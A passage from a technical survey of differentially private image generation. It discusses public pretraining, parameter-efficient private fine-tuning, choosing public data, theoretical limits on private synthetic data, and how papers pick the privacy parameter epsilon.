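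At ε = 1, SPTI had an FID of 26.7 on LSUN's bedroom photographs, compared with 40.4 for Private Evolution. On the celebrity faces of MM-CelebA-HQ, it scored 33.3, compared with 57.0 for a privately fine-tuned diffusion model. All the methods in this comparison started from the same public image model. The 57.0 may not be the best fine-tuning result available, because Bayrooti and colleagues reported 25.9 for Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on the same faces at the same ε. SPTI's scores also come from the pictures that won votes, which often had better FIDs than the new variations.

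SPTI has a privacy weakness that Private Evolution does not. It first captions the private images, and the team did this with commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini, which meant sending the images to an outside company. The privacy analysis counts only the votes as a use of private data, so the guarantee holds only if the captions do not influence the output other than through the votes.

In *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3*, Lin, Baltrusaitis and Wang (2025) replace the pretrained model with a simulator, such as a computer-graphics program or a physics engine. Private images can still vote on the output, because the vote doesn't depend on how the candidates were made. Private Evolution can therefore be used where no suitable pretrained model exists. The team also found that combining simulators with pretrained models improved the results further. The method can also output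 simulator instructions instead of pictures, and running them reproduces the overall pattern of the private observations.

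## Starting from a model trained on public images

Public pretraining means training a generator on images that the developer treats as non-sensitive, such as those in ImageNet, before training it on the private ones. DP-SGD applies only to the second stage, fine-tuning. The generator can therefore produce sharp images before fine-tuning begins, and the privacy noise mainly limits how far it can adapt to the private collection.

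A pretrained generator can produce sharp images without learning anything from the private data. A developer who skipped fine-tuning on the private images would satisfy differential privacy at ε = 0 for the private collection and still publish sharp images, though they wouldn't look any more like the private images than the public ones do. To judge what a pretrained generator has learned from private data, we need to know how good its images were before fine-tuning.

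### How much public images help

DPImageBench allows a fairly clean comparison because most of its diffusion models have networks of the same size. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, DPDM, which uses no public images, had an FID of 110.1, while PDP-Diffusion and PrivImage, which start from models trained on public images, had FIDs of 18.4 and 13.1. Raising ε from 1 to 10 only about halved DPDM's FID, so on this dataset public images helped more than a tenfold increase in the privacy budget.

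PDP-Diffusion is the benchmark's version of a method by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues. They pretrained a much larger network than the benchmark's on ImageNet for 200,000 steps, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 200. It reached an FID of 9.8 at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with a previous best of 26.8 from DP-MEPF. Smaller privacy budgets allowed fewer fine-tuning steps, about 20 at ε = 1, and the FID rose to 15.1 at ε = 5 and 25.2 at ε = 1.

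The team fine-tuned mostly on medium levels of diffusion noise, where the pretrained model had the most to learn. Removing a little noise, or turning almost pure noise into something vaguely natural, is much the same task for any photograph. At medium levels, the network determines what the picture contains, which depends on the collection. This focus on medium levels improved the FID from 11.6 to 9.8.

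Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also checked whether the model had adapted to CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from ImageNet images with 98.0% accuracy. It classified 92% of 50,000 generated images as CIFAR-10. It should have classified most images from an unadapted model as ImageNet, so this is good evidence of adaptation. It is less clear which features of CIFAR-10 the model adapted to, because the two datasets may differ in framing and image processing as well as in content.

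Their best downstream accuracy on CIFAR-10, 88.0%, depends a lot on how they trained the classifiers. A single classifier trained from scratch on 50,000 generated images reached 72.9%. Generating a million images instead raised this to 86.0%, and combining five such classifiers gave the 88.0%. Pretraining the classifier on ImageNet worked about as well as generating more images, reaching 86.6% with only 50,000.

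### Training fewer weights

DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains, so several teams freeze most of the pretrained network. *DP-LDMs* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) trains a whole latent diffusion model on public images, then uses the private images to adjust only its attention modules and the part that reads the class label. Attention modules control which parts of the image or caption the network uses as it draws each area.

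The network for CIFAR-10 has sixteen attention modules, and the choice of which to train mattered:

| Attention modules trained | Trained weights | FID, ε = 10 | FID, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 24.4 million | 25.8 | 33.0 |
| Last 12 | 20.8 million | 15.7 | 28.9 |
| Last 8 | 10.2 million | 8.4 | 22.9 |
| Last 4 | 4 million | 12.3 | 25.2 |

The runs also differed in batch size, clipping norm and length, so the number of weights may not explain the whole pattern. Training the network's convolutional blocks instead gave a far worse FID of 105.5 at ε = 10. Liu and colleagues think this altered the features learned in pretraining.

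DP-LoRA trains even fewer weights. Tsai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, freeze each attention matrix W and add the product of two thin matrices, P and Q:

new matrix = W + PQ.

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. When P is 1,000×16 and Q is 16×1,000, they have only 32,000 weights to train between them. The rank, here 16, limits how complicated the change to W can be.

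Tsai and colleagues found this technique much better than training the attention modules in full, but Liu and colleagues found it slightly worse. The table gives FIDs for CelebA faces at 64×64 pixels, all from models pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-LDM, full attention modules | 21.1 | 16.1 | 14.3 |
| Low-rank version by Liu and colleagues, best rank | 21.5 | 17.6 | 16.0 |
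| DP-LoRA by Tsai and colleagues | 12.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

Other differences in training explain part of the gap. Tsai and colleagues used DPDM's noise multiplicity, with four noisy copies of each image, and adapted the layer that follows each attention module. Their FID at ε = 10 worsened from 8.4 to 12.3 with a single copy, and to 11.2 without adapting that layer. The rank mattered less, with FID staying between 8.4 and 10.0 for ranks from 8 to 64.

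Training too few weights degrades the images even without privacy noise. Tsai and colleagues also tried freezing Stable Diffusion entirely and learning only a new "word" for its prompts from a set of celebrity faces. Without noise, the FID was already 41.1, because a single word can't describe a varied collection well. It rose to 48.9 at ε = 10 and 72.6 at ε = 1.

### When noise destroys the sharp start

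Tsai and colleagues argue that low-rank updates preserve image quality even when they are very noisy, because the new weights can differ from the pretrained ones in only a limited number of ways. This doesn't always hold. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SAPF*, applied DP-LoRA to Stable Diffusion v1.5, which has about a billion weights, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10. The model collapsed:

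| Fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion v1.5 | FID | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DP-LoRA, ε = 10 | 384.3 | 13.3% |
| DP-LoRA without the middle block, ε = 10 | 31.3 | 69.7% |
| DP-SAPF, ε = 10 | 24.6 | 74.6% |
| LoRA without privacy noise | 12.9 | 82.4% |

An accuracy of 13.3% is barely better than guessing among ten classes. Most of the damage came from the attention layers in the middle of the network, where the gradients were small compared with the noise. Leaving those layers unchanged was enough to fix the model. But DPImageBench measured an FID of 27.8 for DP-LoRA on the same dataset with a different pretrained model, so the method doesn't always fail in this way.

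A developer who finds the fragile layers by trial and error has to look at the private data again and again, which breaks the guarantee. DP-SAPF makes the choice privately:

1. Compute the gradient of each attention matrix on the private images, clip it and add noise.
2. Select the matrices with the largest noisy gradients.
3. Train low-rank additions to those matrices with DP-SGD, and freeze everything else.

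The reasoning is that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to each trained weight, so matrices with large gradients have a better signal-to-noise ratio. These matrices also fit the private images worst and need the most adjustment. Gong and colleagues found that results changed little as long as they selected between 20% and 50% of the matrices. The selected matrices tended to be near the network's input and output. Privacy still made the images clearly worse, with an FID almost twice that of the non-private version.

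Another approach adds noise only once, to a summary of the private data, instead of repeatedly to the weights. *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It condenses a private dataset into a short summary, adds the noise, and turns the result into low-rank additions for a frozen ImageNet diffusion model. Across 100 private datasets, it had much lower FIDs than DP-SGD. However, half of the data served as public and the other half as private, and a hospital is unlikely to have public images that match its private ones so closely.

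### Choosing the public images

Pretraining works better when the public images resemble the private ones, but finding out which ones do requires looking at the private data. In *PRIVIMAGE*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2023) train a classifier on ImageNet and use it to assign each private image to one or more ImageNet categories. They count how often each category appears, add Gaussian noise to the counts, and pretrain only on the most common categories. If each image contributes k categories, adding or removing one image changes the vector of counts by a Euclidean distance of √k, so the noise is scaled to √k.

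For labelled data, the program makes a separate selection for each class. It might select ImageNet's zebras to match private pictures of horses, and the generator then learns to draw zebras under the label "horse" before DP-SGD corrects it. The count uses so little of the privacy budget that it hardly affects the later training.

Li and colleagues compared the result with other methods on CIFAR-10, using small diffusion models for all of them:

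| Method | FID, ε = 10 | FID, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 10 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM, no public images | 304 | 340 | 21.3% | 14.7% |
| PDP-Diffusion, all of ImageNet | 66.8 | 87.5 | 30.4% | 22.9% |
| PrivImage, selected images | 27.6 | 29.8 | 68.8% | 66.2% |

These FIDs come from only 5,000 generated images, which tends to raise the score, so they are not comparable with those in other papers. PrivImage's advantage over PDP-Diffusion was much smaller in DPImageBench. Selection may matter most for very small networks, which can't learn all of ImageNet. Selection also helped less on CelebA at 32×32 pixels, where PrivImage's FID at ε = 10 was 19.1 and PDP-Diffusion's was 22.6. ImageNet has no category for faces, so even the closest categories were a poor match.

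PrivImage lost little quality between ε = 10 and ε = 1. One likely reason is that its generator had already trained on public images selected for their rough similarity to the private ones, so it had less left to learn during DP-SGD.

A developer may also have to choose between whole public datasets. To find a match for MNIST, Liu and colleagues considered photographed house numbers, handwritten Japanese characters and handwritten Latin letters. They first computed a private FID between each candidate and MNIST by adding noise to the averages and covariances of the features. At ε = 1 the scores were almost entirely noise, at 8.92, 9.06 and 8.91. When they compared only the averages, which need much less noise, the distances were 0.266, 0.046 and 0.020, and the letters were clearly closest. Letters also gave the highest accuracy when classifiers were trained on the generated digits, reaching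 97.4% at ε = 10, compared with 96.3% for Japanese characters and 94.3% for house numbers.

### Reading a flat curve

If image quality hardly changes with ε, the privacy noise may do little damage, or the model may have had little to learn from the private data. The DP-LDM results that Bayrooti and colleagues report for MS-COCO are a good example of this ambiguity.

On the face of it, training at ε = 1 instead of without privacy cost only 0.6 points of FID. But even without privacy noise, the private photographs improved the model by only one point. A fairer measure is the share of that improvement that survives the noise:

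share kept = (FID before fine-tuning − FID at ε) / (FID before fine-tuning − FID without privacy).

The same paper's results for celebrity faces make a useful comparison. The percentages below are calculated from the published FIDs.

| DP-LDM | Before | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | Share kept, ε = 10 | Share kept, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 13.2 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 12.8 | 90% | 40% |
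| MM-CelebA-HQ | 64.7 | 25.7 | 22.9 | 25.9 | 107% | 99% |

Both curves look fairly flat, but only the one for faces is evidence that privacy noise can do little harm to image quality. On the faces, the model improved enormously from a poor start and kept almost all of the gain at ε = 1. On MS-COCO, it kept most of a tiny gain at ε = 10 and less than half of it at ε = 1. The gain was small because Stable Diffusion's pretraining had already covered this kind of photograph and the public captions described what each image should show. The MS-COCO curve therefore mostly reflects how little there was to learn, and is almost no evidence of how much privacy noise would degrade images from an unfamiliar collection.

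The shares are rough. A half-point difference in FID could be chance, and a share above 100% suggests that the non-private run had poor settings. The shares can still reveal a problem that is not apparent from the final FID. For instance, DP-Wavelet kept 89% of its improvement on the faces at ε = 10 but only 42% at ε = 1.

The distance the weights move during fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much the model learns. Liu and colleagues found that the attention matrices of their CelebA model moved almost the same distance at ε = 10 (74.2) as at ε = 1 (74.0), although the FID rose from 14.3 to 21.1. Noise also moves the weights, so they can move just as far when the model learns less.

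### Tissue, clothing and documents

Medical images are a harder test than CIFAR-10, because ImageNet has many pictures of dogs, trucks and ships but none of stained tissue. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet model on 302,436 Camelyon images from three hospitals, at ε = 10 and δ = 3×10⁻⁶. A classifier they trained on the generated images detected tumour tissue in real images from another hospital with 91.1% accuracy. The best classifier they trained directly on the real images with DP-SGD reached 90.5%, and the best published non-private result was 96.5%.

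Training on ImageNet doesn't teach a model which tissue contains a tumour, so this accuracy must come largely from the private images. Some of it probably also comes from the classifier, which the team pretrained on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues reached 85.4% with DP-LDM at the same ε and suggest this pretraining may explain the difference.

Public photographs can help even when they look nothing like the private images. In DPImageBench, PrivImage had an FID of 10.1 on Camelyon at ε = 10, about half the 20.3 that FETA-Pro later reached without public data. But Camelyon is far larger than most medical collections, and a model fine-tuned on a smaller collection would stay closer to the public images.

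Pretraining can also make the images worse. On FashionMNIST, classifiers trained on DP-LoRA's pictures of clothing were 67.8% accurate at ε = 1 and 72.7% at ε = 10. Classifiers trained on pictures from DPDM, which uses no public images, reached 79.4% and 86.2%. Tsai and colleagues blame the autoencoder, which they had trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and which reproduced clothing poorly. Training it on handwritten letters instead made the results look like line drawings. The autoencoder stays frozen during fine-tuning, so a larger ε doesn't improve it.

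Scanned documents could have the same problem. DP-DocLDM generates them with a latent diffusion model, which can't render text more clearly than its autoencoder can reproduce it. Even clear text would be weak evidence that the model had learned from the private documents, because it could learn crisp letter shapes from public documents while learning little about the layout or wording of the private ones. An evaluation needs to check layout and wording separately.

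### The dispute over public data

As with Private Evolution, the privacy guarantee doesn't cover what the model learned in pretraining. If a private photograph was also in the public data, the stated ε is still correct, but it no longer limits what the model reveals about that photograph.

Overlap between the public and private images is a practical concern when the public images come from the web. Liu and colleagues pretrained a model on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, then fine-tuned it on celebrity faces. Celebrity photographs are common online, so the pretraining data may include some of the same people, or even the same pictures. Such an overlap would also make the test too easy, because the model would appear to learn under privacy noise what it had already learned in pretraining.

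Gong and colleagues acknowledge that Stable Diffusion's training data may overlap with their private datasets. They therefore test several public models and compare methods only within each one. This makes the ranking fair, because all the methods start with the same advantage, but it doesn't show how well any of them would do on images that weren't in the public model's training data. Pretraining a new model on a known dataset would show this, but the team considers that too slow and expensive.

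Florian Tramèr and colleagues raised the broader objection in 2022 that public images may themselves be sensitive, and Liu and colleagues repeat it. A photograph can be easy to download even though the person in it never agreed to its use. If a generator protects the hospital's patients but memorizes photographs of strangers from the web, it has moved the privacy problem from one group to another. Liu and colleagues reply that public data is still the most promising way to get useful results from large models, and they hope for better-curated public datasets.

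That reply is stronger for some images than for others. Private generators trained from scratch already produce very useful handwritten digits at ε = 10, so public data is unnecessary there. For varied colour photographs, giving up public data still greatly reduces image quality. At the same ε, FETA-Pro's FID on CIFAR-10 is about seven times what Ghalebikesabi and colleagues achieved by pretraining on ImageNet.

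## What theory says no private generator can avoid

The results so far concern particular methods, and a new method could do better. Some theorems, however, limit how well any private method can train a model or match a private collection in the worst case. These theorems don't predict blur or FID, and results on ordinary images can be much better than the worst case.

### The cost of private training

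Training means looking for the weights with the lowest average loss over N records. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, worked out how close a private method can get to the best weights. They assumed that:

- the loss on each record is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum
- a small change in the weights changes each loss by only a limited amount
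- the weights stay within a bounded region
- δ is below 1/N

They scaled the problem so that even the worst weights have an average loss at most 1 above the best. For d weights, the unavoidable excess loss is then of order √d/(Nε). (The paper gives √d/ε because it adds up the losses instead of averaging them.)

In a simple hard case, each record is a list of d numbers and the best weights point in the direction of the average record, so good weights reveal d averages. Hiding one record requires adding noise to each average of about 1/(Nε) times the scale of the whole list, and the d errors together have a length of about √d/(Nε) on that scale. Bassily and colleagues proved that no private method can avoid this error and that noisy gradient descent comes within logarithmic factors of it. The same √d limits the signal-to-noise ratio of a single DP-SGD step.

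For DPDM's 1.75 million weights and 60,000 images of digits, √d/(Nε) is about 0.02 at ε = 1, or 2% of the largest possible excess. However, the error bound proved for noisy gradient descent also includes a factor of log²(N/δ), which is about 500 here. That factor raises the bound above 1, the largest possible excess, so the bound provides no guarantee in this case.

The excess also depends heavily on the assumptions. If every loss curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola, it falls to about the square of the earlier figure, or 0.0005. If δ must be zero, the excess rises to d/(Nε), which is far above 1 in this example.

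Image generators don't have convex losses. The lower limit still applies to any broader class of problems that includes the convex ones, but this doesn't show that any particular image generator is one of the hard cases.

### The cost of matching a collection

Other theorems bound how closely synthetic images can match the private ones, however the generator is trained. They use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the images in one collection must move to turn it into the other. In the rest of this section, d is the number of values in an image, such as 784 for a 28×28 digit, not the number of weights as before. Each value lies between 0 and 1, and the distance between two images is their largest difference at any pixel.

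*Private measures, random walks, and synthetic data* (Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin, 2022) proved that when δ = 0 and ε is small and fixed, every private method has an error of at least order N^(−1/d) on some collection. *Algorithmically Effective Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (He, Vershynin and Zhu, 2023) gave a fast method whose error is at most of order (εN)^(−1/d) on every collection when d is at least 2. The method divides the space of images into smaller and smaller cells, adds noise to the number of images in each, and places synthetic images according to the corrected counts.

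The lower limit comes from a counting argument:

1. Take many possible collections, each at least a distance t from all the others.
2. Suppose a private method has an average error of at most t/4 on all of them. Given any one collection, its output then lands within t/2 of that collection at least half the time.
3. Turning one collection into another means replacing at most N images, and each replacement changes a probability by a factor of at most e^ε. Given a single collection, the output must therefore land near each of the others with probability at least ½e^(−εN).
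4. The output can't be near two of them at once, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. There can be at most 2e^(εN) collections.

The space has room for about (1/t)^d images spaced t apart, and the number of well-separated collections grows exponentially with (1/t)^d. To stay within the limit in step 4, (1/t)^d can be at most about εN, so t must be at least about (εN)^(−1/d).

### What this means for raw pixels

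For 60,000 images of digits at ε = 1, (εN)^(−1/d) is 60,000^(−1/784), or 0.986. A mid-grey image is within 0.5 of every possible image, so a program that ignored the data and produced only grey squares would have a better guarantee. Raising ε to 10 lowers the figure only to 0.983, and lowering it to 0.5 at ε = 1 would take 2^784 images, or about 10^236. Boedihardjo and colleagues note that such bounds are useful only in low dimensions, because they stop improving once d is much larger than log N. Here d is 784 and log N is about 11.

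Yet DPDM's digits at ε = 1 were very useful for training classifiers. The theorem doesn't rule this out, partly because pixel distance, like PSNR, penalizes a crisp stroke that is slightly out of place. Moving a black stroke on white by one pixel can produce an image at the maximum distance of 1 from the original, while the grey square is only 0.5 away. FID doesn't compare pixels, so it can be low even when two collections are far apart by this measure.

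### Images that vary in only a few ways

The other reason is that the worst collection is spread throughout the space of possible images, most of which look like static. Real digits differ mainly in a few respects, such as slant, thickness and stroke shape. If images lie on or near a set with only k dimensions, most cells in a fine grid are empty, and the number of occupied cells grows like (1/r)^k instead of (1/r)^d as the cell width r shrinks.

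*Geometry-Adaptive Mechanisms for Private Synthetic Data* (Zare Moayedi, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error can then shrink like (εN)^(−1/k) for k above 1. The method stops dividing a cell once its corrected count is zero and uses part of the privacy budget to choose how finely to divide the rest, so it doesn't require k in advance.

They also proved a matching lower limit for all methods with δ = 0 and ε of at most 1, even if the method is given the exact k-dimensional set. Public pretraining could at best give a generator the set of possible images, so the worst-case private collection would still be just as hard to match.

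*Intrinsic-Dimensional Wasserstein Guarantees for Private Synthetic Measures* (He, 2026) reaches nearly the same rate for k above 2 with a different method. The method requires the images to look k-dimensional only down to a certain scale, which is sensible because any finite collection looks like separate points at a fine enough scale. Neither method has to find the set that the images lie on. The earlier *Differentially Private Low-dimensional Synthetic Data from High-dimensional Datasets* (He, Strohmer and colleagues, 2023) first reduces the number of dimensions privately. Its guarantee works best for data near a flat subspace, but image data can be curved. For example, sliding a digit across a picture traces a curved path through pixel space.

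The table shows (εN)^(−1/k) for 60,000 images. The values of k are examples, not measurements of any dataset.

| Dimension k | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 784 (all pixels) | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.983 |

Low dimension helps greatly, but even at k = 10, halving the figure takes 1,024 times as many images or an ε 1,024 times as large. Only the product of ε and N matters, as with gradient noise over a fixed number of steps.

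The table also leaves out constants that can be large. In the bound of Zare Moayedi and colleagues, a factor that depends on the number of pixels increases the value for ten-dimensional digits from 0.33 to 0.81, and another constant is unspecified. The bound in He's paper includes a factor of d^(3/2), about 22,000 for digits, although no two digits can be more than 28 apart in the straight-line distance it uses. These theorems describe how quickly errors can shrink as collections grow, but they are too loose to certify the quality of a real image generator.

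### A limit on computing time

Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan found a different kind of obstacle, which concerns running time. They studied data that can represent images whose pixels are all either black or white, and considered how often each pair of pixels shows each combination of colours. A 28×28 image has 306,936 pairs. They proved that no private algorithm running in polynomial time can always produce synthetic images that keep all these frequencies accurate. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

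*Computational Hardness of Private Coreset* (2026) outlines the argument using private records that are valid digital signatures, encoded so that checks on small groups of bits show whether a whole signature is valid. If the synthetic records pass enough of these checks, someone can decode a valid signature from them. That signature is either new, and so a forgery that the signature scheme is supposed to prevent, or one of the originals, and so a leak that differential privacy is supposed to prevent.

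The difficulty is in producing whole records. *Private sampling* (2021) cites an extensive literature on releasing such statistics privately without synthetic data. The theorem is also consistent with He and colleagues' fast method, because that method's accuracy guarantee is too weak in high dimensions to preserve all the pairs.

There are two known ways around the obstacle. *Covariance's Loss is Privacy's Gain* (2021) gives an efficient private method that preserves most, but not all, of the frequencies. *Privacy of synthetic data* (2021) preserves all of them but assumes typical data instead of the worst possible data. The theorem's worst case uses encoded signatures, not photographs, so it gives little reason to expect private image generators to fail.

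### The limits for diffusion models

Both lower limits on Wasserstein distance assume δ = 0, so they don't cover DP-SGD, which needs a positive δ. Gao, Hung and colleagues allow a positive δ in *Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models* (2026). They study the score, the direction in which changing an image raises its probability fastest. A diffusion model's denoiser in effect estimates the score at each diffusion noise level.

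They measure the finished model by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 to 1. In the smoothest case they consider, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the best achievable error for the worst distribution is the larger of

N^(−2/(d+4)) and (εN)^(−2/(d+2)).

The first term is the error without privacy, and the second is the error that privacy adds. The second is larger only when ε is below N^(−2/(d+4)). With 60,000 records of two numbers each, that threshold is about 0.026, so a typical ε of 1 would not change the rate.

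For 784 pixels the threshold is 0.97, so by this formula ε = 1 adds no error for digits either, but only because the error without privacy is also 0.97, almost the worst possible. Unless the images have some simpler structure, the problem is hopeless with or without noise. Gao and colleagues suggest that low intrinsic dimension may explain why diffusion models work on images, and they leave private estimators that adapt to it for future work.

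The paper's tests used data with one or two dimensions, including the body mass index and waist size of 7,486 adults. On several one-dimensional distributions, the error in the score fell faster than the worst-case rate as the sample grew. The bound can therefore overstate the error even when the theorem's assumptions hold.

### Privacy from sampling noise

Diffusion models already use random noise to generate images. *On the Inherent Privacy Properties of Discrete Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) examines whether this noise protects the training data without DP-SGD, in models whose data consist of categories instead of continuous pixel values, and finds only weak protection. Releasing m samples from a model trained on N records has a privacy loss of order m/N, about the same as publishing m training records chosen at random. Stopping the denoising early can strengthen the guarantee but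 leaves noise in the samples.

The averaging denoiser in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* gets a privacy guarantee from sampling noise, but the guarantee is weak if every private image contributes to every step. The method therefore draws a small random subset of the private images for each picture it generates and uses that subset at every step.

Privacy loss also varies greatly between steps. By the study's measure, it is roughly inversely proportional to the diffusion noise level, so the loss from a step at level 0.02 is more than a thousand times the loss from one at level 20. The study therefore uses the private denoiser for the early and middle steps and a public model for the final ones.

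These results don't carry over to an ordinary diffusion model. Replacing the neural denoiser with the averaging one during the middle steps changed the final image less than redrawing the random noise for those steps did. During the last steps, the replacement changed the image about nine times as much as redrawing the noise did. The averaging denoiser is therefore a poor stand-in in the steps where privacy is hardest to achieve. Nobody has yet found a workable way to calculate how much one training image can change a neural denoiser's output, so it is still unknown whether sampling noise can give such a model a useful privacy guarantee.

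## How the range of the privacy parameter is chosen

Most papers on private image generators test values of ε from 0.2 or 1 up to 10. This range comes from convention and from the values at which earlier methods worked, not from a theorem, so a developer using real patient or customer data still has to justify their choice of ε.

### The values that papers test

Gong and colleagues' DPImageBench lists the smallest and largest ε in the original paper on each of its twelve methods. It also lists DP-Promise, which Gong and colleagues left out of the benchmark because they found that it does not strictly satisfy DP.

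| Method | Smallest ε | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| GS-WGAN | 0.1 | 85 |
| Private Evolution | 0.1 | 32 |
| DP-MERF, DP-NTK, DPDM, DP-LoRA | 0.2 | 10 |
| DP-Kernel | 0.2 | 1 |
| DP-FETA, DP-LDM, PrivImage, DP-Promise | 1 | 10 |
| DP-GAN | 9.6 | 29 |
| PDP-Diffusion | 10 | 10 |

Nine of the thirteen entries have a maximum ε of 10, and only three go higher. The entry for PDP-Diffusion is incomplete because it omits the results Ghalebikesabi and colleagues reported at ε = 1 and ε = 5.

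The DP-GAN entry cites the 2018 DPGAN paper by Xie and colleagues, but its ε values, 9.6 and 29, do not appear in that paper's text. Both probably come from labels on the paper's figures. They do not match the values for another early method called dp-GAN, for which *Differentially Private Releasing via Deep Generative Model (Technical Report)* (2018) used 4 and 10. Because the privacy accounting in DPGAN was wrong, the entry does not indicate what ε a usable GAN needs.

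### How ten became the usual limit

*DP-CGAN* (Torkzadehmahani, Kairouz and Paten, 2020) was an early attempt to train a high-quality GAN with a single-digit ε, which it observed nobody had yet done, even on handwritten digits. Two years later, *Pre-trained Perceptual Features Improve Differentially Private Image Generation* noted that most private GANs still needed an ε of about 10 to produce digits reasonably close to real ones, and described ε = 10 as "no meaningful guarantee".

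*How to DP-fy ML* takes a more favourable view. It calls ε ≤ 10 an undocumented but widely used goal, and sorts guarantees into three tiers. *How to DP-fy Your Data* applies the same tiers to synthetic data:

- **ε up to 1:** strong protection that follows directly from the definition, though often with very poor data quality.
- **ε up to 10:** reasonable protection. The guide strongly encourages developers to test for leaks and to clean the training data as well.
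- **ε above 10:** little or no formal protection, so these other safeguards become essential.

The guide advises choosing the lowest achievable tier. It assumes the add-or-remove-one definition of neighboring datasets (or a close variant) and a guarantee that covers everything a person contributed. Most image papers protect single images instead, so a result at ε = 10 belongs in the middle tier only if nobody contributed more than one image.

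The definition of differential privacy supports the strictest tier. The case for the middle tier depends on common practice and on evidence that known attacks are less successful than the guarantee allows. Common practice is weak support, because researchers may use ε = 10 mainly to compare their results with earlier papers that used it.

The guide also describes low values of ε as impractical for large diffusion models trained with DP-SGD on complex images. That seems too pessimistic for some datasets. For instance, the Stable Diffusion model that Bayrooti and colleagues fine-tuned on celebrity faces lost little quality when ε was lowered from 10 to 1.

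### Working out an answer from a published curve

The simplest procedure is to set ε as a matter of policy and then make the generated images as good as possible. Gong and colleagues did this for FETA-Pro, whose main results are all at ε = 1. This choice of ε doesn't depend on the private images, but the generated images may be useless.

Other developers choose ε based on image quality. They train models at several values and pick the one above which quality levels off, or they set a minimum quality and look for the smallest ε that reaches it.

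Published results for CelebA faces at 32×32 pixels illustrate these two rules. DP-MEPF adds noise once, to average features from a network trained on ImageNet. Its developers compared it with a GAN they pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with DP-SGD. The table gives the FIDs for both methods, using the simplest version of DP-MEPF.

| Model | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.2 |
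|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MEPF | 16.3 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 25.5 |
| Pretrained GAN | 58.1 | 66.9 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 109.1 | 192.0 |

The ε at which FID levels off can depend on how much worse an FID the developer accepts. If the developer accepts any FID within 10% of the value at ε = 10, ε can be lowered to 1 for DP-MEPF but has to stay at 10 for the GAN. With a 20% tolerance, the lowest acceptable ε is still 1 for DP-MEPF but falls to 2 for the GAN.

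This rule also does not account for image quality. At ε = 2, the GAN is close to its own best result, but its FID is four times DP-MEPF's. The plateau that Schwabedal and colleagues found on MNIST was also well below the quality of a GAN trained without noise.

Setting a minimum image quality avoids that problem. If the FID must be at most 25, DP-MEPF needs ε = 0.5 and narrowly misses the limit at 0.2. The GAN fails at every setting. DPDM, which uses no public images, passes at ε = 10 with an FID of about 21 and fails at ε = 1 with about 72, so its smallest usable ε is between 1 and 10. The smallest usable ε for these faces therefore depends heavily on the model. It also depends on the FID limit, since lowering the limit to 20 would raise the ε DP-MEPF needs from 0.5 to 1.

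### Other measures and other collections

The choice of measure can change the answer even for a single model. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Privacy-Preserving Data Synthesis*, tested several methods on FashionMNIST. Two of them responded very differently to ε:

| Method and measure | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MERF, FID | 101.0 | 102.3 | 97.1 | 139.8 |
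| DP-MERF, accuracy | 73.0% | 71.7% | 72.4% | 69.7% |
| DP-Sinkhorn, FID | 90.8 | 164.3 | 216.2 | 260.5 |
| DP-Sinkhorn, accuracy | 77.5% | 65.4% | 56.3% | 44.3% |

The accuracy figures are for a convolutional network trained on the generated images. DP-MERF's FID levels off at ε = 1 and gets much worse at 0.2, but accuracy falls by less than three percentage points from ε = 1 to 0.2. DP-Sinkhorn, which trains its generator on a noisy measure of the distance between real and generated images, does not level off by either metric.

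The choice of ε also depends on the type of classifier. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, DP-MEPF's digits gave 80% accuracy with a small neural network and 76% with logistic regression. If 80% were required, ε = 0.2 would be enough for the neural network, but logistic regression would need the next setting tested, ε = 1, where it reached 82%.

A threshold from one collection can also be far too low for another. On CIFAR-10, the labelled version of DP-MEPF had an FID of 56.5 at ε = 1, 92.0 at ε = 0.5 and 268.3 at ε = 0.2. Image quality declines much more steeply than on CelebA, partly because CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class and CelebA has over 200,000 in total. At a given ε, the noise added to an average is inversely proportional to the number of images, so the noise for a hospital with 2,000 scans would be about a hundred times as large as for CelebA.

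### Raising ε until the images look good

Xie and colleagues recommended choosing an ε large enough that image quality hardly suffers. This is a circular way to decide on privacy, because ε is meant to limit what the output can reveal about one record, and here the developer sets that limit according to the quality of the output. The choice does not depend on how much risk the people in the photographs would accept.

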